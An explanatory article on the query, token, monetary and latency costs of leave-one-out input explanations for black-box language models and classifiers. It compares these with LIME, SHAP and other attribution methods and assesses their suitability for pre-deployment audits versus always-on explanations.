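# The Query Cost of Leave-One-Out Explanations and Their Use in Pre-Deployment Audits

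## Leave-one-out explanations and black-box access

A leave-one-out (LOO) explanation shows which parts of an input most affected one output of a machine-learning model. To produce one, someone deletes one part of the input, runs the model on the rest, records how much the output changes, and restores the part before deleting the next. This requires only the ability to run the model, so it works on systems whose owners keep the internals private. However, explaining a decision that took one run can take dozens or hundreds of runs. Whether that is practical depends on how long the inputs are, how many decisions need explaining, and how soon the explanations are needed.

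A leave-one-out explanation removes a piece of a single input without changing the model. Statisticians also use "leave-one-out" for a form of cross-validation in which they drop one example from the training data and fit the model again.

### Who asks for an input explanation

LOO is one of a family of methods that score, or at least rank, each piece of an input by how much it mattered to a prediction. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) calls these methods importance measures. The result applies to only one prediction, so it may show that the word "refund" drove the routing of one customer's message without showing what drives the routing of the next.

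*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists risk screening, policy compliance, case triage and ticket routing as uses of text classifiers in finance and human-resources software. The developer of a ticket router wants to know why it sent a complaint to the wrong team, since the same fault will probably recur. An auditor wants to know whether a screening model responds to the duties in a job history or to the name of a school. An applicant the model rejects wants a reason that someone can check.

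Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, write that people have to decide whether to trust a model when they plan to act on a prediction and when they choose whether to deploy the model. These decisions put very different demands on an explanation method, because a company deploys a model once and then acts on its predictions all day.

### The LOO score, with a six-word example

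The piece that the auditor deletes at each step is the unit, which may be a token, a word, a sentence or a paragraph. One request to the model with one input is a call, or query. The output score is the single number that the auditor compares from call to call. For a classifier it is usually the probability of the label that the model predicted on the full input, and the LOO score of unit *i* is then

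$$\text{LOO}(i) = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x_{-i})$$

where $x$ is the full input, $x_{-i}$ is the same input without unit *i*, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the model predicts for $x$. Zhang and colleagues use this formula with words as the units. Their explanation is the list of words in order of score, highest first.

Suppose a model labels film reviews positive or negative, and its input is "A slow but deeply moving film". The probabilities in the calls below are invented.

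| Call | Input | Word removed | P(positive) | LOO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A slow but deeply moving film | none | 0.86 | |
| 2 | slow but deeply moving film | A | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 3 | A but deeply moving film | slow | 0.95 | −0.09 |
| 4 | A slow deeply moving film | but | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 5 | A slow but moving film | deeply | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 6 | A slow but deeply film | moving | 0.31 | 0.55 |
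| 7 | A slow but deeply moving | film | 0.84 | 0.02 |

Explaining a prediction for this six-word review takes seven calls, one with the full text and one with each word removed. The ranked list is "moving" (0.55), "deeply" (0.07), "but" (0.06), "film" (0.02), "A" (0.01) and "slow" (−0.09), and an interface that highlights one word would highlight "moving". The negative score means that the model becomes more confident that the review is positive when "slow" is removed. In call 6, which removes "moving", the probability of "positive" falls to 0.31, so the model's prediction changes to negative. The score is still computed from the probability of "positive" because that was the label in call 1.

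The six scores add up to 0.62, but this total has no meaning because the method doesn't divide the original 0.86 among the words. In call 6, removing "moving" leaves "A slow but deeply film", which is ungrammatical, so some of the drop to 0.31 may come from the broken phrase rather than the loss of the word. Madsen and colleagues point out that deleting or masking tokens is likely to give the model inputs unlike any in its training data, and that researchers rarely address this problem.

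### Where the method came from

The idea was applied to images before text. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus tested whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and with a ball still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". This method is called occlusion, which means hiding part of an input, by deletion or masking, to see how the output changes. LOO occludes one unit at a time and leaves every other unit in place.

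Another picture in the same work showed a car with writing on it. The strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the writing, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Someone who had full access to the internals but looked only at that feature would have misidentified which part of the car most affected the output. Occlusion measures the effect on the output directly, which is one reason to consider it even when other methods are available.

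Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did the same with language. They erased single components of word vectors, hidden units inside the network, and whole words, and Madsen and colleagues credit them with leave-one-out for text. Unlike the score above, theirs is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the *correct* label, so it requires a labelled example. Benchmarks provide these, but a live decision has no correct label yet, only a predicted one. The ratio also has no upper limit, since its divisor approaches zero as the model approaches certainty. In one of their sentiment models "masterpiece" averaged 104, whereas a difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1.

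Li and colleagues found the negative scores most useful. Removing a word with a strongly negative score helps the model reach the right answer, so a list of these words shows what misleads it. "Revelatory" was near the top of the list, from a review that called a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. The review was negative, but the word pushed the model towards a positive reading. "Bonehead", in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", pushed it towards a negative reading of a positive review. The method began as this kind of error analysis, done by developers with time to spare.

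### LIME and Kernel SHAP

Two better-known methods also delete parts of the input and watch the output, but they delete many random subsets and fit a simple model to the results.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, samples many variants of the input and calls the model on each. For text, it creates the variants by deleting random sets of words. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the outputs, and the words with large coefficients count as important.

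*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed Kernel SHAP, which also fits a linear model to the results of random deletions but weights the samples so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added.

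LIME and SHAP differ in how they weight the samples. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, showed that Shapley values fit LIME's general scheme and justify one particular weighting, which differs from the one used in LIME's published examples.

Six words have 64 subsets, and LOO uses seven of them: the full input and the six that lack one word. A thirty-word message has more than a billion subsets, so Kernel SHAP has to estimate Shapley values, which it does by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* says Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred calls. LOO takes 31 for the thirty-word message. It also involves no sampling of its own, so two auditors who query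 the same deterministic model get the same list, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in how LIME builds its explanations. However, because LOO removes only one word at a time, it doesn't measure the effects of words in combination.

### Three levels of access

All of these methods need a number to compare across calls, and the quality of that number depends on what the model's owner exposes. Black-box access means that the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. The output may be text alone or text with probabilities, and these two situations are quite different. Access to the model's weights goes beyond both.

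If the auditor of the film-review model can see only its text output, the label is "positive" for the full input and for five of the six shortened ones, and "negative" when "moving" is missing. "Moving" therefore scores 1 and every other word scores 0, so the auditor can't rank the other five. In a longer review with several words of praise, deleting any one word may leave the label unchanged, and then every word scores 0. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* suggests relying on text output as a fallback for closed models, but warns that the explanations are likely to be much rougher.

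If the model samples its answers with some randomness, an auditor can recover some of the detail by repeating each call and counting how often the answer is "positive". However, this takes many calls for little precision. Repeating each of the seven inputs 100 times takes 700 calls, and the LOO score of a word such as "deeply" would still have a standard error of about 0.05. That is precise enough to distinguish "moving" from the other words, but not to rank "deeply", "but" and "film" reliably. Where the output is free text with no label, the auditor can use the similarity between the original answer and the new one as the output score.

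The formula works as written when the model returns output probabilities. A purpose-built classifier returns a probability for each label. A large language model returns a probability for each possible next token, usually as a logarithm ("log probability" or "logprob"). A logprob of −1.02, for example, is a probability of about 36%. Zhang and colleagues turn such a model into a classifier by giving it a fixed prompt, assigning a token or short string to each label, and rescaling the label probabilities to sum to 1. If "positive" gets 0.60, "negative" gets 0.10 and other tokens get the remaining 0.30, the rescaled probability of "positive" is 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. Some providers return only the few most likely tokens, so the probability of a label missing from the list is unknown, though it cannot exceed that of the least likely token listed.

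Access to the weights gives the auditor gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes slightly, as well as attention patterns and the network's other internal values. It also lets the auditor run the model on their own hardware, where each call typically costs less than a paid one. Occlusion remains useful even with this access. Madsen and colleagues compared nine importance measures on versions of the language model RoBERTa that they had trained to handle masked words. They found that the occlusion-based measures were generally more faithful than the gradient-based ones, meaning that they better reflected what drove the model's output. The auditor of a closed model cannot do that training, so the result only partly supports using occlusion through an API.

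### Which commercial APIs return probabilities

The strongest commercial models increasingly return only text. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists log probabilities as unsupported for the model. OpenAI's guide to the model family, *Using GPT-6*, says that developers must omit the request for log probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none", a setting that stops the model from working through a problem before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

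The rule creates a difficulty for audits even where probabilities are available. If a company runs GPT-6 Sol with reasoning on and its auditor turns reasoning off to obtain probabilities, the explanation describes a configuration that the company does not use.

Support can also differ between models in the same family. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user with reasoning set to "none" got the twenty most likely tokens from GPT-5.4 but could not get the same request to work on GPT-5.4 mini.

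*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025, but users later reported them missing from newer models. One wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun rejecting requests that had worked until that day. Another, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither 3.1 Pro nor 3.6 Flash returned them, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer Interactions API omits the relevant fields. These user reports are weaker evidence than a provider's documentation, but anyone can check a given model with one test call. Anthropic's Claude models return no log probabilities, according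 to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*.

An auditor who plans an audit using the LOO formula should therefore make that test call first. If the provider stops returning probabilities halfway through, the auditor must either use the coarse text-only score or repeat each query a hundred times instead.

### The claim under test

Zhang and colleagues at the business-software company Workday use LOO to check whether explanations stay the same when a user makes a typo or rewords a sentence. They use "black-box access" to mean an interface that returns a probability for every label, and they ran their tests on models with public weights, which can supply these probabilities. The method takes *n* + 1 queries per instance, where *n* is the number of words in the input. They write that this "may be too expensive for always-on production explanations", but that the method is "well suited for pre-deployment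 validation and for selective auditing workflows".

An always-on explanation is one the system computes for every decision it makes in service. Pre-deployment validation happens before the model goes live, on a sample of inputs the company chooses. Selective auditing means explaining a chosen subset of live decisions.

The first half of the claim concerns money and waiting time. Zhang and colleagues don't define "too expensive" by price, traffic volume or time limit, but anyone who knows the length of the inputs can work out the bill, provided they account for the number of tokens growing faster than the number of calls. The second half also depends on whether the method's results reveal something true about the model, since otherwise it isn't suitable for validation. Zhang and colleagues concede in their limitations that their test measures stability, not faithfulness, so a model can pass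 it and still be "stably misleading".

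## Counting the calls and tokens for one explanation

An input of *n* units takes *n* + 1 calls, just as the six-word film review took seven. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) reach the same count in *AttriBoT* for documents they split into sentences or paragraphs. They note that explaining an answer this way can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating it. A longer input increases both the number of calls and the amount of text in each call.

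### Why exact scores need n + 1 calls

Unless the auditor already knows something about how the model behaves, no method can produce exact LOO scores with fewer calls. Suppose the auditor of the film-review model skips the call that removes "moving". The other six calls returned probabilities between 0.79 and 0.95, but the probability for "A slow but deeply film" could still have any value. Two models could agree on every other input and return 0.31 and 0.85 for this one, which would make the score of "moving" 0.55 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. The auditor could not tell them apart with calls on other inputs, such as the review with two words missing. The same argument applies to every unit.

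The call on the full input is easier to avoid. A live system has already made that call to reach its decision, so if the company stored the probability, explaining the decision later takes only *n* more calls. Once the label is known, the ranking does not depend on this call, because every score is the same starting value minus the probability after a deletion. Repeated words allow another small saving, since deleting either "very" from "a very very good film" leaves the same text and one call covers both.

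These savings barely change the total. An auditor who assumes that only a few units matter can estimate the scores with fewer than *n* calls, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on that assumption.

### How the tokens add up

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that each unit is one token. Every token of the input then appears in *n* of the *n* + 1 calls, all except the one that removes it, so the input contributes *n* × *n* tokens in total. Most calls also carry fixed text that the auditor never deletes, such as an instruction to label a message "urgent" or "routine". If this text has *c* tokens, it appears in all *n* + 1 calls, and the total number of input tokens is

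$$n^2 + c(n+1)$$

The film review had no instructions, and the seven inputs in its table do contain 36 words.

If an input of *N* tokens is divided into *n* units of any size, the explanation takes $nN + c(n+1)$ tokens in total. With units of *g* tokens each, *n* is *N*/*g*, so both the calls and the tokens fall by a factor of about *g* compared with one-token units. The table below assumes 100 tokens of instructions and compares one-token units with units of 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence.

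| Input length in tokens | Calls, one-token units | Input tokens, one-token units | Calls, 20-token units | Input tokens, 20-token units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 201 | 60,100 | 11 | 3,100 |
| 2,000 | 2,001 | 4,200,100 | 101 | 210,100 |
| 20,000 | 20,001 | 402,000,100 | 1,001 | 20,100,100 |

A single decision on the 200-token message uses 300 input tokens, including the instructions, so the token-by-token explanation uses about 200 times as many. For the 20,000-token document, the ratio is about 20,000. In general, explaining a decision uses about *n* times as many input tokens as making it.

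Using sentence-sized units reduces the total for the 20,000-token document from 402 million tokens to about 20 million, but the auditor then learns which sentence mattered and not which word in it. Zhang and colleagues delete words, so their totals fall between the two columns, close to the one-token case, because most common English words are one or two tokens long.

Making a text ten times longer multiplies the calls by about ten, but the effect on total tokens depends on how long the instructions are. Lengthening the text from 200 to 2,000 tokens multiplies the total by 70, and lengthening it from 2,000 to 20,000 multiplies it by 96. The first increase is smaller because instructions make up a third of the tokens at the shortest length. When the prompt is long and the message is short, the total grows almost linearly with message length. Explaining a 30-token message with 1,000 tokens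 of instructions and worked examples takes 31,900 tokens, 31,000 of them from the prompt. Explaining a message twice as long takes 64,600.

Any text that the auditor never deletes counts towards *c*. For example, if the auditor deletes tokens only from the 200-token work history in a 2,000-token job application, *n* is 200 and *c* is 1,900 (the 100 tokens of instructions plus the other 1,800 tokens of the application). The explanation then takes 201 calls and 421,900 tokens, about a tenth of what testing the whole application would take.

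An auditor who runs the model on their own hardware can convert tokens into computation. Using the common approximation of two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel put the cost of LOO at

$$2PT\,|C|\,(|C|-1)$$

operations for a model with *P* parameters and a text of |*C*| units with *T* tokens each. This covers only the deletion calls and ignores instructions. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of 2,000 one-token units, it comes to about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The approximation leaves out the part of the model's work that grows with the length of the text in each call, so it is somewhat too low for very long inputs.

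Zhang and colleagues describe the cost of LOO as the cost of a call multiplied by the average number of words plus one. This gives the right number of calls, but it can understate the number of tokens when inputs vary in length, because each call on a longer input also contains more tokens. A 100-token message and a 300-token message together need 402 calls, the same as two 200-token messages. If each call also includes 100 tokens of instructions, the first pair uses 140,200 tokens and the second uses 120,200.

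Zhang and colleagues publish cost multipliers of 1 for BERT-base (a small classifier with 110 million parameters), 64 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 636 for a model with 70 billion. They describe these figures as including the factor of *n* + 1, but the values match the ratios of the model sizes alone. The figures therefore compare the computation needed to run different models, and anyone who wants to know how much more computation an explanation takes than a decision still has to multiply by the number of calls.

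### Repeating calls when outputs vary

The count of *n* + 1 assumes that the same input always returns the same number. With commercial APIs it often doesn't, even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so in theory its answers should never change.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to changes in server load. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server processes together, which an auditor on a shared API can't control because it depends on other customers' traffic.

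A cheap check is to send the full input ten times and look at the spread of the probabilities. If single calls vary with a standard deviation of σ, an LOO score, which is the difference between two calls, has a standard error of σ√2. Repeating every call *r* times lowers this to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/r}$$

and raises the number of calls to *r*(*n* + 1). With σ at 0.01, a score from single calls has a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the score of the word "A" in the film review. Lowering the error to 0.005 takes eight repeats, or 1,608 calls for a 200-unit input. Each further halving of the error quadruples the calls.

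Those repeats are necessary only if small scores matter. An auditor checking whether one word dominates, as "moving" did with a score of 0.55, can ignore noise of this size.

### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

The variation is much greater when the model writes free text at a normal temperature, because two answers to the same prompt may differ in wording, content or both. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis for this case, which compares sets of answers instead of single ones.

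The auditor first collects *s* answers to the original prompt. For each token, they then find *k* near neighbours, meaning words that are close to it in meaning. Rauba and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest these, and for "senior" it gave "top-tier", "high-ranking" and "upper-level". The auditor swaps in one neighbour at a time and collects *s* answers to each edited prompt. An embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together. The auditor can then measure how far the answers have moved with a quantity called the energy distance:

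$$E = 2\,\bar{d}(Y, Y') - \bar{d}(Y, Y) - \bar{d}(Y', Y')$$

Here $Y$ is the set of answers to the original prompt, $Y'$ is the set of answers to the edited one, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between pairs of answers. If the swap makes no difference, answers from different sets are about as far apart as answers from the same set, and *E* is close to zero.

To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor pools the two sets and reshuffles them into two random groups several hundred times. The p-value is the share of reshuffles in which the random groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. Reshuffling uses answers the auditor already has, so it needs no further calls. A token's final score and p-value are averages over its neighbours and over every place it occurs.

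If the auditor reuses the original answers throughout, the number of calls is

$$s + nks$$

For a 200-token prompt with three neighbours per token and 20 answers per prompt, this takes 20 + 200 × 3 × 20 = 12,020 calls, about 60 times as many as LOO. With 40 answers, the default in the sample code from Rauba and colleagues, it takes 24,040 calls. Their published algorithm draws a new set of original answers for every swap, which is unnecessary and would roughly double either figure. The embeddings and suggested neighbours also require requests, but to other models.

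The extra calls let the auditor tell a real effect from chance. In a clinical example, Rauba and colleagues listed the five words with the largest effect on a model's answer about a patient with heart failure, and none of the effects was statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the model is stable. It also means that the order of the five words could be due to random sampling. An auditor who made each call only once could not have known this. With few answers per prompt, though, the test can also miss real effects.

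The method also differs from LOO in that it tests whether the model's answer depends on the choice of word, not whether it depends on the word being there at all. Replacing "moving" with "touching" in the film review would probably leave the answer unchanged, so "moving" would get a low score, although deleting it reverses the prediction. Swaps have the advantage of usually leaving a grammatical sentence.

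An auditor who suspects a specific part of the input can avoid most of these calls. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to a single edit chosen by the auditor. The method estimates how far the answers shift and whether the shift is significant, and it too requires only repeated answers and embeddings. With 20 answers per version, testing whether the name of one school changes a screening model's answers would take 40 calls, however long the application is.

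### When the model returns only text

A classifier that returns probabilities generates at most one token per call, so nearly all the tokens used for an explanation are input. When a model returns free text without probabilities, it has to generate a complete answer on every call for the auditor to compare with the original answer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to score that comparison, including the similarity of the two answers' embeddings.

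If the answers average *m* tokens, an explanation adds *m*(*n* + 1) output tokens. With answers of 256 tokens, the maximum that Rauba and colleagues allowed, LOO on a 200-unit input generates 51,456 tokens. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis makes 12,020 calls on the same input and generates up to 3.1 million tokens. A model that reasons before answering also generates reasoning tokens on every call. At 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, the LOO explanation adds another 201,000 output tokens.

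An auditor can instead measure how probable the original answer becomes after each deletion, if the system can return the probability of text the auditor supplies. The model then processes the original answer instead of generating a new one, and the answer's tokens count towards *c*. This is faster because a model can process the tokens of an existing text together but has to generate new ones in sequence.

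The two approaches produce different rankings. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained a summarisation model's output on news articles, rankings based on text similarity correlated at 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on log probabilities, depending on the similarity measure. An auditor without access to log probabilities uses more tokens and gets a noticeably different ranking.

### How LOO compares with other methods

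The user chooses how many samples LIME takes, and the usual number is high. The default is 5,000, both in the implementation examined in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) and in the ELI5 library's text explainer. In one of the paper's experiments, LIME explains a small decision tree's output on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words. Running a decision tree 5,000 times takes almost no time, but a large language model is far slower. LOO would need only 30 calls for the same 29 words.

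Some users choose fewer samples. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) notes that earlier studies used as few as 500 and compares explanations made with several sample sizes to those made with 5,000. It warns that too few samples leave LIME without enough data to fit its linear model and recommends choosing a number large enough for each dataset.

Kernel SHAP also lets the user set the number of calls. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected five language models, used 200 random combinations of adjectives per question. The paper describes this number as a compromise, precise enough to detect the adjectives with large effects. With 285 questions, the main experiment took 57,000 calls per model. Repeating it with three prompt templates and then in five fixed contexts, with 100 combinations per question for each template and context,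 brought the total for all five models to about 1,425,000 calls. Removing the adjectives one at a time would have taken 101 calls per question instead of 200.

For other methods, the number of calls grows with the length of the input. C-LIME, a variant of LIME from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, uses 5 or 10 calls per unit. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for combinations of units that matter together. Its number of calls grows only with the logarithm of *n*, but is large even when *n* is small. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SPEX takes about 20,000 calls for 100 units, and tests a successor that needs fewer, using 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* calls.

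The table shows the number of calls for one explanation if each call needs to run only once. The count for Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis is instead based on three neighbours and 20 answers.

| Method | Rule | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | *n* + 1 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |
| C-LIME | 5*n* to 10*n* | 500–1,000 | 5,000–10,000 | 50,000–100,000 |
| LIME | fixed by the user | 1,000–5,000 | 1,000–5,000 | 1,000–5,000 |
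| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* | 1,300–5,300 | 20,000–80,000 | not tested |
| Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis | *s* + *nks* | 6,020 | 60,020 | 600,020 |
| SPEX | grows with log *n* | about 20,000 | about 30,000 | not tested |

The ProxySPEX figure for 1,000 units extrapolates from a rule that Butler and colleagues tested on inputs of up to 512 units. SPEX and ProxySPEX need more calls than LOO partly because they also provide information about combinations of units, which LOO does not.

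At 100 units, every other method in the table needs at least five times as many calls as LOO. LIME begins to need fewer calls than LOO at 1,000 units if the user sets 1,000 samples, and at 5,000 units with the default of 5,000. For a 10,000-unit document, LIME needs between a tenth and a half as many calls as LOO.

At these lengths, however, LIME's smaller budget may be too small to produce a useful explanation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Focus-LIME* that the number of samples must rise with the number of units, because LIME has to estimate one coefficient per unit. They ran LIME with 1,000 samples on yes-or-no questions about full legal contracts and scientific papers, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. They deleted the words that LIME ranked highest and measured how much the output changed. The score was 0 for both models on both kinds of document, meaning that LIME had failed to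 find the words that mattered.

The documents could be explained, since scores rose to between 0.27 and 0.54 when Liu and colleagues first narrowed each one to its most relevant passages and then applied LIME to those. If LIME needs even a few samples per unit to work on a full document, it takes more compute than LOO at any length. Liu and colleagues did not test LOO on these documents, and it could fail for a different reason, because the answer may not depend on any single word in a 6,000-word contract.

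## The cost of explaining every live decision

A company might use a language model to route 100,000 support tickets a day, each 200 words long. Without explanations, the system makes 100,000 calls a day, or slightly more than one a second. With an LOO explanation for every ticket, it makes 201 calls per ticket, one for the decision and one for each word left out. That comes to 20.1 million calls a day, or about 233 a second.

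To estimate the token use of these calls, assume that each word is one token, the instructions take 100 tokens and the model answers with a one-token label. Each ticket then uses 60,100 input tokens, as in the earlier table, and the system processes 6.01 billion input tokens a day instead of 30 million. At 1.3 tokens per word, which is closer to real English, the total would be about 20% higher.

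### The daily bill at December 2026 prices

API providers charge per million tokens and price input and output separately. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model, at $8 for input and $40 for output. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for high-volume work such as classification and routing, costs $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs the same as Fable, and its cheaper GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku. Anthropic's prices were current on 5 December 2026, while OpenAI's come from its November list for Astra and its September list for Luna. The table leaves out taxes, regional surcharges and negotiated discounts.

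| | Frontier model ($8/$40) | Cheap model ($0.10/$0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only, per day | $244 | $3 |
| Decisions and explanations, per day | $48,884 | $611 |
| The same, with explanations at the batch price | $24,564 | $307 |
| Decisions and explanations, per ticket | $0.49 | $0.006 |
| Decisions and explanations, per year | $17.8 million | $223,000 |

With either model, explaining the tickets costs about 200 times as much as routing them. Few companies would pay $17.8 million a year for this, so Zhang and colleagues are right about frontier models. Their claim is doubtful for cheap models, because a company that receives 100,000 tickets a day probably spends far more than $611 a day answering them.

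Explanations from Fable may be worse as well as more expensive, because the company would have only the coarse text-only score, whereas GPT-6 Luna can return probabilities when reasoning is off.

Reasoning raises the bill further. On all four models an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so 60 tokens of reasoning cost as much as the 300 input tokens in a call. Some models don't let users turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as the lowest reasoning setting for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives its price as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 100 reasoning tokens per call would add $100,500 a day to an input bill of $60,100.

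The same arithmetic applies to models that write long answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) calls the computational cost of methods that alter the input "prohibitive" for generative tasks. For a classifier that returns one token, the output accounts for less than 2% of the bill.

### Discounts for waiting and for repeated text

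Anthropic and OpenAI both halve their prices for batch requests, which the provider processes when it has capacity rather than immediately. OpenAI also offers smaller discounts for shorter waits, 30% for up to two hours and 40% for up to eight. These terms suit an audit, whose results nobody needs within seconds, but not a screen that highlights the important words while an employee reads a new ticket. However, a company that only wants an explanation on file in case a customer complains later could use the batch price for every decision.

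The other discount is for repeated text. With prompt caching, the provider saves the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with exactly the same text. Reading from the cache costs 2.5% of the normal input price on Fable 5.2, 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 10% on Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Storing the text costs 25% more than the normal input price, but at 233 calls a second this charge is negligible.

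Every LOO call on a ticket starts with the same instructions, which caching could reuse, but the prompts are too short to qualify. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* sets a minimum of 512 tokens for the current Claude models, and OpenAI sets one of 1,024 for GPT-5.6 and later. A 300-token call gets no discount from either.

Lengthening the instructions can therefore reduce the bill. On Fable, 512 cached tokens cost as much as 13 ordinary ones, while the original 100 tokens of instructions cost full price. Adding worked examples until the instructions reach 512 tokens would save about $14,000 a day. The same change would save nothing on GPT-6 Luna, where 1,024 cached tokens cost as much as 102 ordinary ones. The company would also have to use the longer prompt for its real decisions, or it would be explaining a different configuration.

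Caching saves the most money when the prompt is long. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, Fable input would cost $353,600 a day without caching and about $40,000 with it.

In a long document, an auditor can also cache the text before the deleted unit, since it stays the same from call to call. This text averages half of the document across all the deletions, so caching it can reduce the cost of the document's own tokens by at most about half. It also slows the work down, because a cached passage becomes available only once the first response that uses it has started, so calls sent at the same moment can't share it.

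### Delay and throughput

Delay is the time between a decision and its explanation, and throughput is the number of calls the system completes per second. Longer inputs affect them differently.

No deletion depends on the result of another, so the company can send all the calls for a ticket at once. If each call takes half a second, 201 calls take about 100 seconds one after another but little more than half a second in parallel. A 2,000-word ticket would also take little more than half a second, plus the extra time the model needs to process a longer text. But it would require about ten times as many calls, and the company would have to pay for all of them.

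Sending calls in parallel works only within the provider's caps on the calls and tokens that each customer may send per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* explains that whichever cap the customer reaches first applies. The table compares the ticket system's average needs with the highest standard limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* and in OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra.

| | Ticket system | Claude Fable 5 models | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
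|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | 13,958 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 15,000 |
| Tokens per minute | 4.2 million | 4 million (input) | 10 million (input) | 40 million |

The system exceeds both limits on Fable and the call limit on Haiku. Anthropic also caps spending on this tier at $200,000 a month, and the Fable system would reach that cap on its fifth day. Customers can ask for higher limits, and caching makes the token limit easier to meet because Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache.

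A small shortfall in throughput builds into a long delay. At 13,000 calls a minute, the Haiku system would fall 1.38 million calls behind each day. Clearing one day's backlog would take an hour and 45 minutes, and after a week a new ticket would wait more than twelve hours for its explanation.

GPT-6 Astra's limits cover the average load with 7% to spare, but customers don't write at an even rate. If all the tickets arrived within eight hours, the system would need about 42,000 calls a minute, nearly three times the limit. Short bursts could also exceed the limit, because Anthropic warns that it may enforce a per-minute limit as a smaller per-second one. Here that would be about 217 calls a second, and one ticket would use almost all of them.

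For long documents, the token limit is the tighter one. Explaining a 20,000-token document by deleting one token at a time uses 402 million tokens. At the limit of 4 million tokens a minute, that takes about 100 minutes, even if the company sends nothing else.

Batch requests have their own limits. Anthropic allows 500,000 in the queue at once, so the queue would have to empty every 36 minutes to keep up with the tickets. OpenAI limits the number of queued tokens instead, and its 15-billion-token queue for GPT-6 Astra would hold about two and a half days of tickets.

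### What hosted explanation services allow

Cloud companies already sell live explanations, mainly for models customers run on the same platform. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions* (2022) that its explanation service now took "seconds or less" instead of minutes. The service uses Kernel SHAP, and its documentation shows how much computing a live explanation can take.

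According to AWS's *Synthetic dataset*, the default number of samples for an input of *n* features is 2*n* + 2,048, except for very small inputs. Explaining a 200-word ticket therefore takes 2,448 predictions, about twelve times as many as LOO. AWS's *Troubleshooting guide* gives a limit of 60 seconds per request, so the model would have to make at least 41 predictions a second for one explanation to finish in time. The guide's suggestions for requests that time out include using faster hardware, sending the model many inputs together and taking fewer samples.

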